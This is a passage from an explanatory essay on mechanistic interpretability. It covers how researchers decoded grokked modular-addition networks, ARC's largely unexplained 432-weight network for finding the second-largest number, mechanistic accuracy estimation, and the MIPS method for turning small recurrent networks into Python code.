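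The loss in accuracy from using a readable model therefore depends on the task. On the Broward data the loss was close to zero, probably because nobody can predict reoffending well from those columns. It is larger on most TabArena datasets, and in chess it was about 250 Elo points. Some researchers are trying to reduce this loss by making foundation models more readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) takes up the idea of basing each prediction on similar past cases that a user can inspect, as doctors and lawyers often do.

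## Modular addition: a learned algorithm decoded after training

The Broward rule list is readable because researchers chose a readable form before training. Researchers trained an ordinary neural network to do modular addition without trying to make it readable, then worked out what it had learned.

Modular addition is the arithmetic of clock faces. Eight hours after 7 o'clock it is 3 o'clock, because 7 + 8 = 15 and the dial starts again after 12. Mathematicians say that 7 + 8 = 3 modulo 12, and any other whole number can replace 12. Many programming languages can do this with one short expression, `(a + b) % 12`, so nobody needs machine learning for it. But the task suits research on networks because the right answers are known, which leaves only the question of how the network reaches them.

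### From memorising to generalising

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113. It receives two numbers from 0 to 112, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score. The numbers arrive as bare labels, so nothing in the input indicates that 8 comes after 7. A table of weights, called the embedding, turns each label into a list of 128 numbers. An attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input, combines the two lists. A layer of 512 neurons then processes the result. The network has more than 200,000 weights.

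Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs, so it had memorised its examples. Accuracy on the test pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). After about 10,000 epochs, it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

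### Adding by rotation

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights represents numbers as angles. It places the number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/P$, $P$ is the modulus, $k$ is a whole number called the frequency, and $2\pi$ is a full turn. On a twelve-hour dial ($P = 12$) with $k = 1$, consecutive hours are 30° apart. With $k = 5$, they are 150° apart, so they are no longer adjacent.

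The embedding stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which give the point's position on the circle. The attention and neuron layers then combine the two inputs, using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

These give the angle of the sum. Finally, the output weights score each candidate answer $c$ by how close its angle is to that of the sum:

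$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The right answer always scores 1, because it differs from $a+b$ by zero or a multiple of $P$. The network computes these scores at several frequencies and adds them up.

For 7 + 8 on a twelve-hour dial with $k = 1$, the angles are 210° and 240°. Their cosines are −0.87 and −0.5, and their sines are −0.5 and −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is the angle for 3. The table gives the scores of some candidates at this frequency and at $k = 5$.

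| Candidate | Score at $k=1$ | Score at $k=5$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

With $k = 1$ alone, the wrong answers 2 and 4 score almost as high as the right one. They score low at $k = 5$, so adding that frequency widens the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer from 0.13 to 1. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency would give the best wrong answer a score of 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

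### Testing the explanation

The first evidence for this account was that the weights were periodic. Any list of 113 numbers can be broken down into waves of 56 frequencies, and random weights would contain some of each. In the trained embedding, only six frequencies had any noticeable strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them.

Nanda and colleagues then compared the formula with the network's output scores. A weighted sum of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies accounted for 95% of their variance. There are about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of two inputs and a candidate answer, so the sum's five adjustable weights could hardly have matched them by chance. For 433 of the 512 neurons, they also found a formula based on waves of a single frequency. Replacing these neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and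 didn't change accuracy.

The strongest evidence for this account came from removing frequencies from the scores. Removing any one of the five made the network's performance much worse. Keeping only the components of those five reduced its already tiny loss by 70%. So the account included everything the network needed, and what it left out slightly hurt performance.

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it at earlier stages of training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 epochs the network memorised its training pairs. From then until about epoch 9,400 the trigonometric algorithm gradually formed, although accuracy on new pairs barely changed. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the memorised material disappeared.

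They attribute both changes to weight decay, which constantly shrinks all the weights during training. The trigonometric algorithm works with smaller weights than memorising needs, so weight decay favours it. Networks trained without weight decay or something similar never moved from memorising to the trigonometric algorithm.

Test results alone would have shown no progress for thousands of epochs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes grokking as the controlled setting where this kind of measurement has worked most completely. But researchers must already know the finished algorithm to make these measurements, and Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when test results would suddenly improve.

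### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the clock and reported that some very similar networks use another one. They trained networks on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. The clock has to multiply the cosines and sines of the two inputs, which they thought ordinary attention made possible. Fixed attention can only average the two points on the circle.

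The average is the midpoint between the two points, somewhere inside the circle. On a clock dial, the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the direction of half past seven, and the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, half past one. Both pairs add up to 3, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Every answer has a line like this, and the area closest to it forms two opposite slices of a pizza. The network only needs to work out which pair of slices the midpoint is in, and its score for a candidate is

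$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the distance from the midpoint to the centre, which is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. For example, 1 and 7 add up to 8, while 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so this method can't distinguish the two sums. Using several frequencies helps, because two numbers that are almost opposite at one frequency may be close together at another.

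Zhong and colleagues tested this on a network with fixed attention by cutting its embedding down to one circle. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. As the pizza account predicts, accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between the two inputs. Overall accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, while a network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three.

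Some networks combined several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm, and others used more complicated methods that did not involve circles. The task and the training examples are therefore not enough to predict which method a network will learn.

### How the neurons do their part

Neither study had explained what happens inside the neuron layer. Nanda and colleagues had described its inputs and outputs. Zhong and colleagues had run every possible input through it and confirmed that the output fitted their account. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue that listing a layer's output for every input gives no understanding of how it works, because an explanation should be shorter than a list of every case.

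They studied networks with fixed attention. In these, each neuron receives a wave shifted by some angle $\phi$ and cuts off its negative half, a function known as ReLU. It then adds to the scores of the candidate answers according to a second wave, shifted by $2\phi$. The neurons that share a frequency have shifts spread fairly evenly around the circle. Yip and colleagues realised that adding up such neurons is like estimating the area under a curve by dividing it into rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and with infinitely many neurons the total would be

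$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The midpoint of the two inputs gives half the angle of their sum, and the neurons together convert this half angle into a score based on the full angle.

In the main network that Yip and colleagues examined, the rectangles' total area differed from the true area by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also calculated a guaranteed limit on the error from the weights alone, without running every input. This limit was much looser, at 48% to 70%, because they did not fully understand how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel out. The network that finds the second-largest number in a list has to meet a stricter standard of this kind.

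Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the scores of their supposed pizza network, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. Most neurons carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which the pizza account had not included. When the two inputs are almost opposite each other, this wave raises the score of the right answer, compensating for the pizza algorithm's weakness on such inputs.

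The researchers trained 151 networks that differed only in their random starting values and data splits. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, as the explanation requires, for every neuron they considered. Most of the others had only a few exceptions. Even on this task, though, an explanation of one network may not fully fit another.

### Whether there are really two algorithms

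McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets people identify a number from its remainders. For example, 7 + 8 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The only number on a twelve-hour dial with both remainders is 3.

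A network can get the first remainder from a frequency of 4. Each hour then advances the angle by 120°, so hours three apart share an angle. A frequency of 3 gives the second remainder. But 113 is prime, so no frequency divides the dial this neatly. Instead, each frequency picks out a loose group of candidates close to the right answer on its own circle, and with enough frequencies, only the right answer scores well on all of them.

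McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers. They also proved that a network can separate right answers from wrong ones using a number of frequencies that grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Increasing the modulus from 100 to 10,000 should therefore only about double the number of frequencies.

A few months later, much the same team went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), concluding that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded two networks Zhong and colleagues had trained, one said to use the clock and the other the pizza. In both, the signals reaching the neurons formed a filled disc, as they should if the network averages the two points. The clock would have produced only the rim. They found the same similarity across hundreds of networks they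 trained themselves.

This is good evidence against the idea that attention multiplies the cosines and sines in these networks. It doesn't overturn the rest of what Nanda and colleagues found, because the disagreement concerns the middle of the computation. On all these accounts, the networks convert numbers into waves at a few frequencies and give the highest score to the candidate whose wave fits the sum. The dispute also shows that an explanation can predict a network's scores well and still be wrong about an intermediate step.

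He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most complete account so far in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, though for a simpler network with 512 neurons and no attention, which adds modulo 23. They compare the neurons to voters. Each neuron favours the right answer but also some wrong ones, depending on the shift of its wave. When the shifts are spread evenly, most of the errors cancel. They proved, for a slightly idealised version of the network, that the only errors left are smaller peaks at twice each input. For 3 + 5, the network gives its highest score to 8, with peaks half as high at 6 and 10.

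This also helps explain an odd experimental result. He and colleagues replaced the ReLU function in a trained network's neurons with squaring, without further training, and the network still got every answer right. When they used cubing instead, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing. With evenly spread shifts, the network depends only on the part of the function that gives the same output for an input and its negative, which squaring has and cubing lacks.

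### Reading a rule that nobody foresaw

People already knew how to program modular addition, but nobody had told the network to use waves and angles. They learned its method only by examining the weights after training. This contradicts the coding argument's assumption that people cannot read a learned rule if they could not foresee it.

This case supports premise 2, that anyone who understood the learned rule could write it as ordinary code. A programmer can write a loop that sums $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies for each $c$ and returns the $c$ with the highest total. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's own scores with a weighted version of this sum, the loss on new pairs fell. Nobody would use such a program, since `(a + b) % 113` is simpler and faster.

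Decoding the network reveals more than its answers, which anyone could predict by doing the sum if it adds perfectly. A network that has memorised its training pairs gives the same answers on those pairs as one that has learned to add, and reading the weights can show which it is doing. Knowing the algorithm, unlike just knowing how to add, also lets people predict what will happen when they damage the network, such as which pairs it will get wrong if only one circle is left.

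Theorists have since made the learned rule easier to predict. He and colleagues showed that each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies, which then compete. The winner is usually the one that starts strongest and whose input and output waves are closest to alignment. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts the order in which frequencies appear in a related task, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to predict, from the training data, what structures the weights may form. These results reduce what Stein and Raidl call learning opacity, at least for this task. However, the theorists knew which structure to explain because others had already found it in trained networks.

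### What made this network easier to read

Modular addition is a tiny task with a known answer, and researchers can check an explanation against every possible input. The mathematics of waves also suits the task particularly well, and without that mathematics researchers might have seen no order in the weights.

According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier researchers looked for the same kind of waves in networks trained on modular multiplication and found all frequencies present, with no clear pattern. The paper applies a different set of waves, suited to multiplication. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if you write each nonzero number as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so 2 × 6 equals 3⁵, which is 5. Someone who didn't know this might have concluded that the network was unreadable. Researchers have no comparable theory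 of faces or everyday conversation to guide their search for patterns.

Even with these advantages, the analysis took a great deal of manual effort, according to Nanda and colleagues. In a later review of the forum post that first presented the result, *a mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking*, Nanda wrote that "even this model has some details we didn't fully understand". In 2025 McCracken and colleagues still didn't know how many neurons a network needs for each frequency, or why adding a layer can make it use far fewer frequencies. Researchers have also decoded some addition inside much larger networks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a group of 28 neurons that handles sums, months and weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, though people already knew the right answers to this task too.

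## Finding the second-largest number: a tiny network not yet understood

Nanda and colleagues decoded a modular addition network with more than 200,000 weights, but nobody has yet fully explained another network that has only 432 and a task just as easy to program. The smaller network belongs to *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, released the collection in January 2026 as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand large language models completely, a goal that divides interpretability researchers.

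The task ARC has studied longest is finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For a sequence `x` of ten numbers, a Python programmer can do this in one line:

`sorted(range(10), key=lambda i: x[i])[-2]`

This sorts the positions by the numbers they hold and takes the last but one.

### How the network reads a sequence

The networks for this task are recurrent, which means that they receive the numbers one at a time and update a running summary, the hidden state, after each one. The hidden state $h$ is a list with one activation for each hidden neuron, and it starts at zero. When the number $x_t$ arrives, the network computes

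$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t),$$

where $W^{hh}$ and $W^{hi}$ are tables of weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last of the $n$ numbers, a third table turns the hidden state into a score for each position:

$$\text{scores} = W^{oh}h_n$$

The position with the highest score is the network's answer.

ARC wrote the weights of a two-neuron version by hand. It handles sequences of two numbers, where the second-largest is simply the smaller one:

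$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}+1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&+1\\+1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}+1&-1\\-1&+1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the inputs are 1 and then 3. The first input gives the neurons the values 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 1 and 0. When the 3 arrives, the first neuron gets −1 + 0 + 3 = 2. The second gets 1 − 0 − 3 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The scores are then 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network picks the first number, 1.

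| Inputs | State after first input | State after second input | Scores | Number picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, −2 | the first, 1 |
| 3, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | −2, 2 | the second, 1 |

For any two inputs, the first neuron ends up with the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, or zero if it doesn't. The second neuron does the reverse. The network is therefore right whenever the two numbers differ.

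### Deducing accuracy from the weights

A mechanistic estimate is an estimate of a network's accuracy deduced from its weights rather than measured on a random sample of inputs. ARC thinks that explaining why a trained network performs well amounts to producing such an estimate. Some estimates are poor, such as an estimate of 10% by someone who knows only that the network chooses among ten positions.

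ARC judges an estimate partly by comparing its error with the error from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat. If a network is right about 95% of the time, 10,000 random sequences will typically show its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and a tiny network can process them very quickly. ARC still conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if given suitable advice about the network. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

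Competing with sampling matters because some failures are too rare for sampling to find. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) imagine a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of $10^{-18}$, so observing it would take around $10^{18}$ samples. Someone who had discovered the three conditions inside the system could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

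ARC's other measure is surprise accounting, which it set out in an earlier post, *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It measures how many coincidences remain once someone has given an explanation, including any coincidences in the explanation itself:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The unit is the bit. A fact that had a one in two chance of being true takes one bit to specify, and a fact that had a one in $2^{11}$ chance takes 11.

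The post's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses that all come up heads, which amounts to 256 bits of surprise. The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. Noting this takes one bit of explanation and lowers the remaining surprise to about 106 bits. One half of the circuit is also the negation of the other half, and the OR of a statement and its negation is always true. Checking this pattern gate by gate brings the explanation to 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

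ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights. A lookup table can count as an explanation if no other explanation has lower total surprise.

ARC asks for a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy rather than a proof. A proof has to allow for every way in which parts of the network might interact, including interactions that make no practical difference, so the guaranteed figure is often far from the true one. For modular addition, the limit that Yip and colleagues proved on the error was more than ten times the error they measured. In a mechanistic estimate, researchers can assume that parts of a network are unrelated until someone finds a connection, much as people assume that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has proved it.

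### Networks with 10 and 32 weights

ARC also trained a two-neuron network for sequences of two numbers. It has ten weights and makes about one mistake in 13,000. After a rescaling that leaves its answers unchanged, its weights have the same signs as the hand-written ones, but most differ in size.

This network only multiplies by fixed weights, adds, and cuts off negative values. The plane of possible inputs therefore divides into six regions, and within each one the difference between the network's two scores is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with fixed positive coefficients. In four regions, the coefficients differ in the direction that gives the right answer. In the other two, the network would always be right if the coefficients were equal, and training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048.

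This small inequality slightly tilts the line where the network switches its answer away from the line where the two numbers are equal. The network is wrong on inputs between the two lines, which make up about one part in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$ of the plane, or one in 13,000. This agrees with the measured error rate. Getting the same precision by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

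The explanation costs about 40 bits:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of ten weights, and whether each of four weights is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients are nearly equal in two regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC thinks training plausibly applied about 40 bits of optimisation, since the coefficients would probably not have come out nearly equal otherwise. It is therefore fairly comfortable saying that it fully understands the network, though it reached the 40-bit figure by judgement rather than measurement.

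Checking every region soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC's next network has four neurons and 32 weights, handles sequences of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Researchers found approximate symmetries that reduced the number of separate checks. Their method roughly matched sampling, and they believe they more or less fully understand this network too, though they are less sure of this than they are for the previous network.

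Both analyses support premise 2, that anyone who understood a learned rule could write it as code. ARC used what it learned from the ten-weight network to write the perfect version by hand, and its analysis of the 32-weight network led to a hand-written version that is right 99.99% of the time.

### The network with 432 weights

ARC has not managed to explain a network with 16 hidden neurons that finds the second-largest number in a sequence of ten with 95.3% accuracy. Researchers looked for groups of neurons that depend little on the others and began with neurons 2 and 4.

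At each step, neuron 2 takes the previous sum of the two neurons. Neuron 4 takes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. If the sequence begins 4, 9, 6, they go through these values:

| Number received | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 | 0 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number beats it. Their sum is the largest number so far. (If all the numbers are negative, both stay at zero.)

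Neurons 7, 6 and 1 build on these two. Neuron 7 computes how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest one, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. After 4, 9, 6, neuron 7 has the value 3, because 6 is 3 less than 9. Neuron 6 leaves out the 9, so 6 is the largest number left and the neuron's value is 0. Neuron 1 leaves out the 4, but 9 is still the largest number, so its value is also 3.

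Leaving a number out of a sequence lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second-largest. ARC used this idea to write a network by hand that computes, for each of the ten positions, the maximum of the other nine numbers. It has 22 hidden neurons and is right 99% of the time.

ARC could not get much further with the trained network. Most of the 11 remaining neurons have many strong connections, so they don't separate into small groups. Researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-written network. Their descriptions of the five decoded neurons are only approximate, and the errors matter more for neurons that depend on several others. Most importantly, the partial account did not let them adequately estimate the network's accuracy. ARC says an estimate as good as sampling would be a major research breakthrough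 for this network and for most of the larger ones in the collection.

Unlike Nanda and colleagues, the researchers also could not test an explanation on every possible input, because the numbers in these sequences can take any value. Nobody has found existing mathematics that fits this network as well as waves fit modular addition.

### What readers worked out

After ARC posted the challenge on a forum, one reader studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The signals reaching them depended mainly on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest arrived. A formula using these three quantities explained 99.2% of the variance, or closer to 95% for some subsets. The reader only partly understood how the weights produced this pattern, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

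Another reader, Martin Keane, found that disabling almost any neuron badly reduced the network's accuracy, so an explanation that leaves out most neurons must be far from complete. When Keane replaced every input except the two largest with zero, the network was right 100% of the time. Its mistakes on ordinary sequences therefore seem to come from the smaller numbers, which shouldn't affect the answer.

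According to Keane, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the sequence goes on, and the output weights convert the angle into a position. This is a little like the modular addition network, which converts an angle into a sum. A smaller shift in the hidden state distinguishes sequences where the largest number comes before the second-largest from those where it comes after.

ARC replied that Keane seemed to be getting close, and asked whether the argument could become a mechanistic estimate, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights rather than observing them while the network ran. Keane then worked out which neurons ReLU sets to zero at each step. Once these are known, the remaining steps only multiply and add, so a single table of weights can replace them. But each pair of positions for the largest and second-largest numbers needs its own table, and a sequence of ten numbers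 has 90 such pairs. Keane was unsure whether this was what ARC had asked for. The explanation may be correct, but with 90 cases it is closer to a lookup table than to the one line of Python.

### Estimates for untrained networks

Later in 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described this kind of estimation for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". ARC had decided to develop white-box methods, which use a system's internals, for networks with random weights first. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares this plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and extending the method through training is the inductive step, which Hilton expects to be much harder.

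Work on the base case has gone fairly well. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple layered networks. Their algorithm starts with a description of how the inputs are distributed and uses the weights to work out how each layer's activations are distributed, without running any input through the network. It tracks each neuron's average activation, how pairs of neurons vary together and, in the more detailed versions, relationships among three or four neurons.

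For networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was about 10 to 100 times smaller, and with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that mechanistic methods can match any other way of estimating such averages, provided they have a record of how training chose the weights. If so, someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play any games.

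ARC launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average outputs of its neurons within a fixed compute budget. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that in Phase 1, where the networks had 32 layers, the best methods were mostly variations of sampling. For Phase 2, which closed in October 2026, the organisers made the networks wider and halved the number of layers to give mechanistic methods a better chance.

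One Phase 1 entry scored 4.2 times better than ordinary random sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes how the program ran every network on the same 66,048 inputs, spaced so that their average was unusually representative. The choice of inputs did not depend on the weights. An estimate can therefore beat random sampling without understanding of the network, so ARC's test works only if the method is also mechanistic.

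*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that "mechanistic" still has only an informal definition. The researchers had hoped to find a formal substitute by showing that some mechanistic method always beats random sampling by a certain margin. AI systems, which are much better at formally stated problems, could then have searched for methods with that margin. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the researchers verified in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The counterexample does not affect the matching sampling principle, which remains a conjecture.

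ARC expects that for trained networks, its estimation method will need more than the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to monitor training, detect structure as it appears in the network, and pass it to the estimation method as advice. If ARC is right, researchers may have to reduce what Stein and Raidl call learning opacity before they can do much about the opacity of the finished network.

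### Opacity without a difficult task

According to premise 1, people use learning where nobody can write down the rule. The rule for finding the second-largest number is easy to write down, but the trained network is still hard to read. Sutton's view that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex can't explain this, because the task involves no knowledge of the world. The opacity must come from how training arranged the computation. Training rewarded right answers and did nothing to favour neurons that form separate groups with clear functions.

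The trained network's small size may also make it harder to understand. It has 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights, while the hand-written network has 22 hidden neurons and, counted in the same way, 726 weights. Nobody has shown that a readable network with only 16 neurons could be right 95.3% of the time. Some neurons in the trained network may have had to do several jobs because there were too few for each job to have its own. But the researchers chose the number of neurons, so this would still result from the method and not from the task.

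The 432-weight network is also only one example, and few people have worked on it. Several teams have studied modular addition for years and still correct one another's accounts. Similar effort may let people understand this network. But the network is strong evidence against the idea that opacity appears only in tasks too hard for people to program.

### Whether ARC asks too much

Most people would say they understood a network if they could describe what its parts do and predict its answers. They would not require a way to calculate its accuracy from the weights with less computation than testing it on sampled inputs. A mechanic can understand an engine without being able to deduce how often it will break down. By this standard, failure to find such a method is weak evidence that a network is opaque.

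ARC's standard also differs in kind from the coding argument's. Neyman and colleagues want "full, algorithmic understanding", in which a computer program uses the explanation to produce the estimate. They accept that the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. A network could therefore pass ARC's test and still be opaque in the coding argument's sense, meaning that no person can state the rule and use it to predict what the network will do.

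The 432-weight network does badly by that standard too. The rule "pick the second-largest number" predicts 95.3% of its answers, but people knew that rule before anyone trained the network. Neither ARC nor the two readers offered a rule that predicts which sequences the network gets wrong. So the network is still largely opaque, although ARC's talk of a formidable research challenge overstates the problem for someone who only wants to know roughly what the neurons do.

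Asking for a number is also useful in practice because it can expose an explanation that only seems complete. Five of the trained neurons fit the explanation that the network computes maxima with one position left out. But the hand-written network that works this way is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one, so the trained network must be doing something else as well.

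## Turning what was learned into ordinary code: MIPS, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Once ARC's researchers understood two of their smallest networks, they wrote better versions by hand. Other researchers have automated converting networks to code, or skipped the network and had a computer search for the code directly. Both approaches produce ordinary programs, so we can see what follows when a learned rule becomes code, as premise 2 says an understood rule can.

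### From hidden states to a Python program

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS, a method that automatically turns small trained networks into Python programs. The networks are recurrent, like the one that finds the second-largest number. In one task, the network adds two binary numbers, receiving one digit of each at a time, starting from the right.

MIPS trains networks of increasing size until one gets every test answer right, then looks for the smallest that can do so. The weights of this network still look random, partly because many different sets of weights give the same answers. For example, doubling a hidden activation and halving the weights that use it leaves the output unchanged. MIPS uses this freedom to convert the weights to a standard form, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

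Next, MIPS runs the network on its training examples and collects the hidden states. In the adding network, 10,000 of them formed four tight clusters. Four clusters can store two bits, here the digit of the answer and the carry. A system that only moves between a fixed number of states is a finite-state machine, and a table listing the next state for each combination of state and input describes it completely.

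In tasks with whole numbers, the hidden states often lie on a regular grid, and MIPS has to work out which numbers the grid points represent. Michaud and colleagues give the example of the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, and the values equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the network is storing those four whole numbers, stretched and shifted.

Finally, MIPS looks for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a loop. For binary addition it produced a program that works like this one, rewritten here with clearer names:

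```
def add(first, second):
    carry = 0
    answer = []
    for p, q in zip(first, second):
        answer.append(carry ^ p ^ q)
        carry = int(carry + p + q > 1)
    return answer
```

The line with `^` writes a 1 if an odd number of the carry and the two digits are 1, and the line below it carries a 1 if at least two of them are. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program goes through these steps:

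| Place from the right | Digits | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 100, which is 4 in binary. Children learn the same carrying method for decimal addition, but the network learned it without being given the rule.

Michaud and colleagues then translated the program into Dafny, a language for proving that programs are correct, and proved that it correctly adds all of the roughly one million pairs of ten-digit binary numbers. Testing a sample of the pairs could not have given the same assurance, and it would have been hard to prove this from the original weights.

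Premise 2 describes a person who understands a rule and then writes the code. With MIPS the code comes first, and people read it to understand the rule, though sometimes it doesn't help much. MIPS extracted two programs from a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list. With the steps that simplify the network's weights, it produced a program that stores the five numbers and adds them. Without those steps, it produced one that does the same job with lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480` and gives its answer as 483 minus one of the variables. Both are short Python programs, but few readers would guess what the second one does.

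### Why MIPS failed on about half the tasks

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, so for the other 30, a network had learned the task perfectly but MIPS could not extract the rule.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the tasks when given examples of the inputs and outputs and three attempts at writing a program. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't, including binary addition. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so its score doesn't show how well current language models would do. A more lasting difference is that language models are trained on a great deal of human-written code, whereas MIPS works only from a network that learned the task from examples. MIPS could in principle extract an algorithm that nobody has written down, though the tasks in this test all had known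 solutions.

Michaud and colleagues identify two main reasons for the failures. In some networks the hidden states lay close to a grid, but noise put a few wrong numbers in the table. A person could guess the formula from the table, but the automatic search worked only if every entry was right. Other networks stored information in continuous quantities, so there was no finite set of states to find. This happened when the task was to say which number had appeared most often so far.

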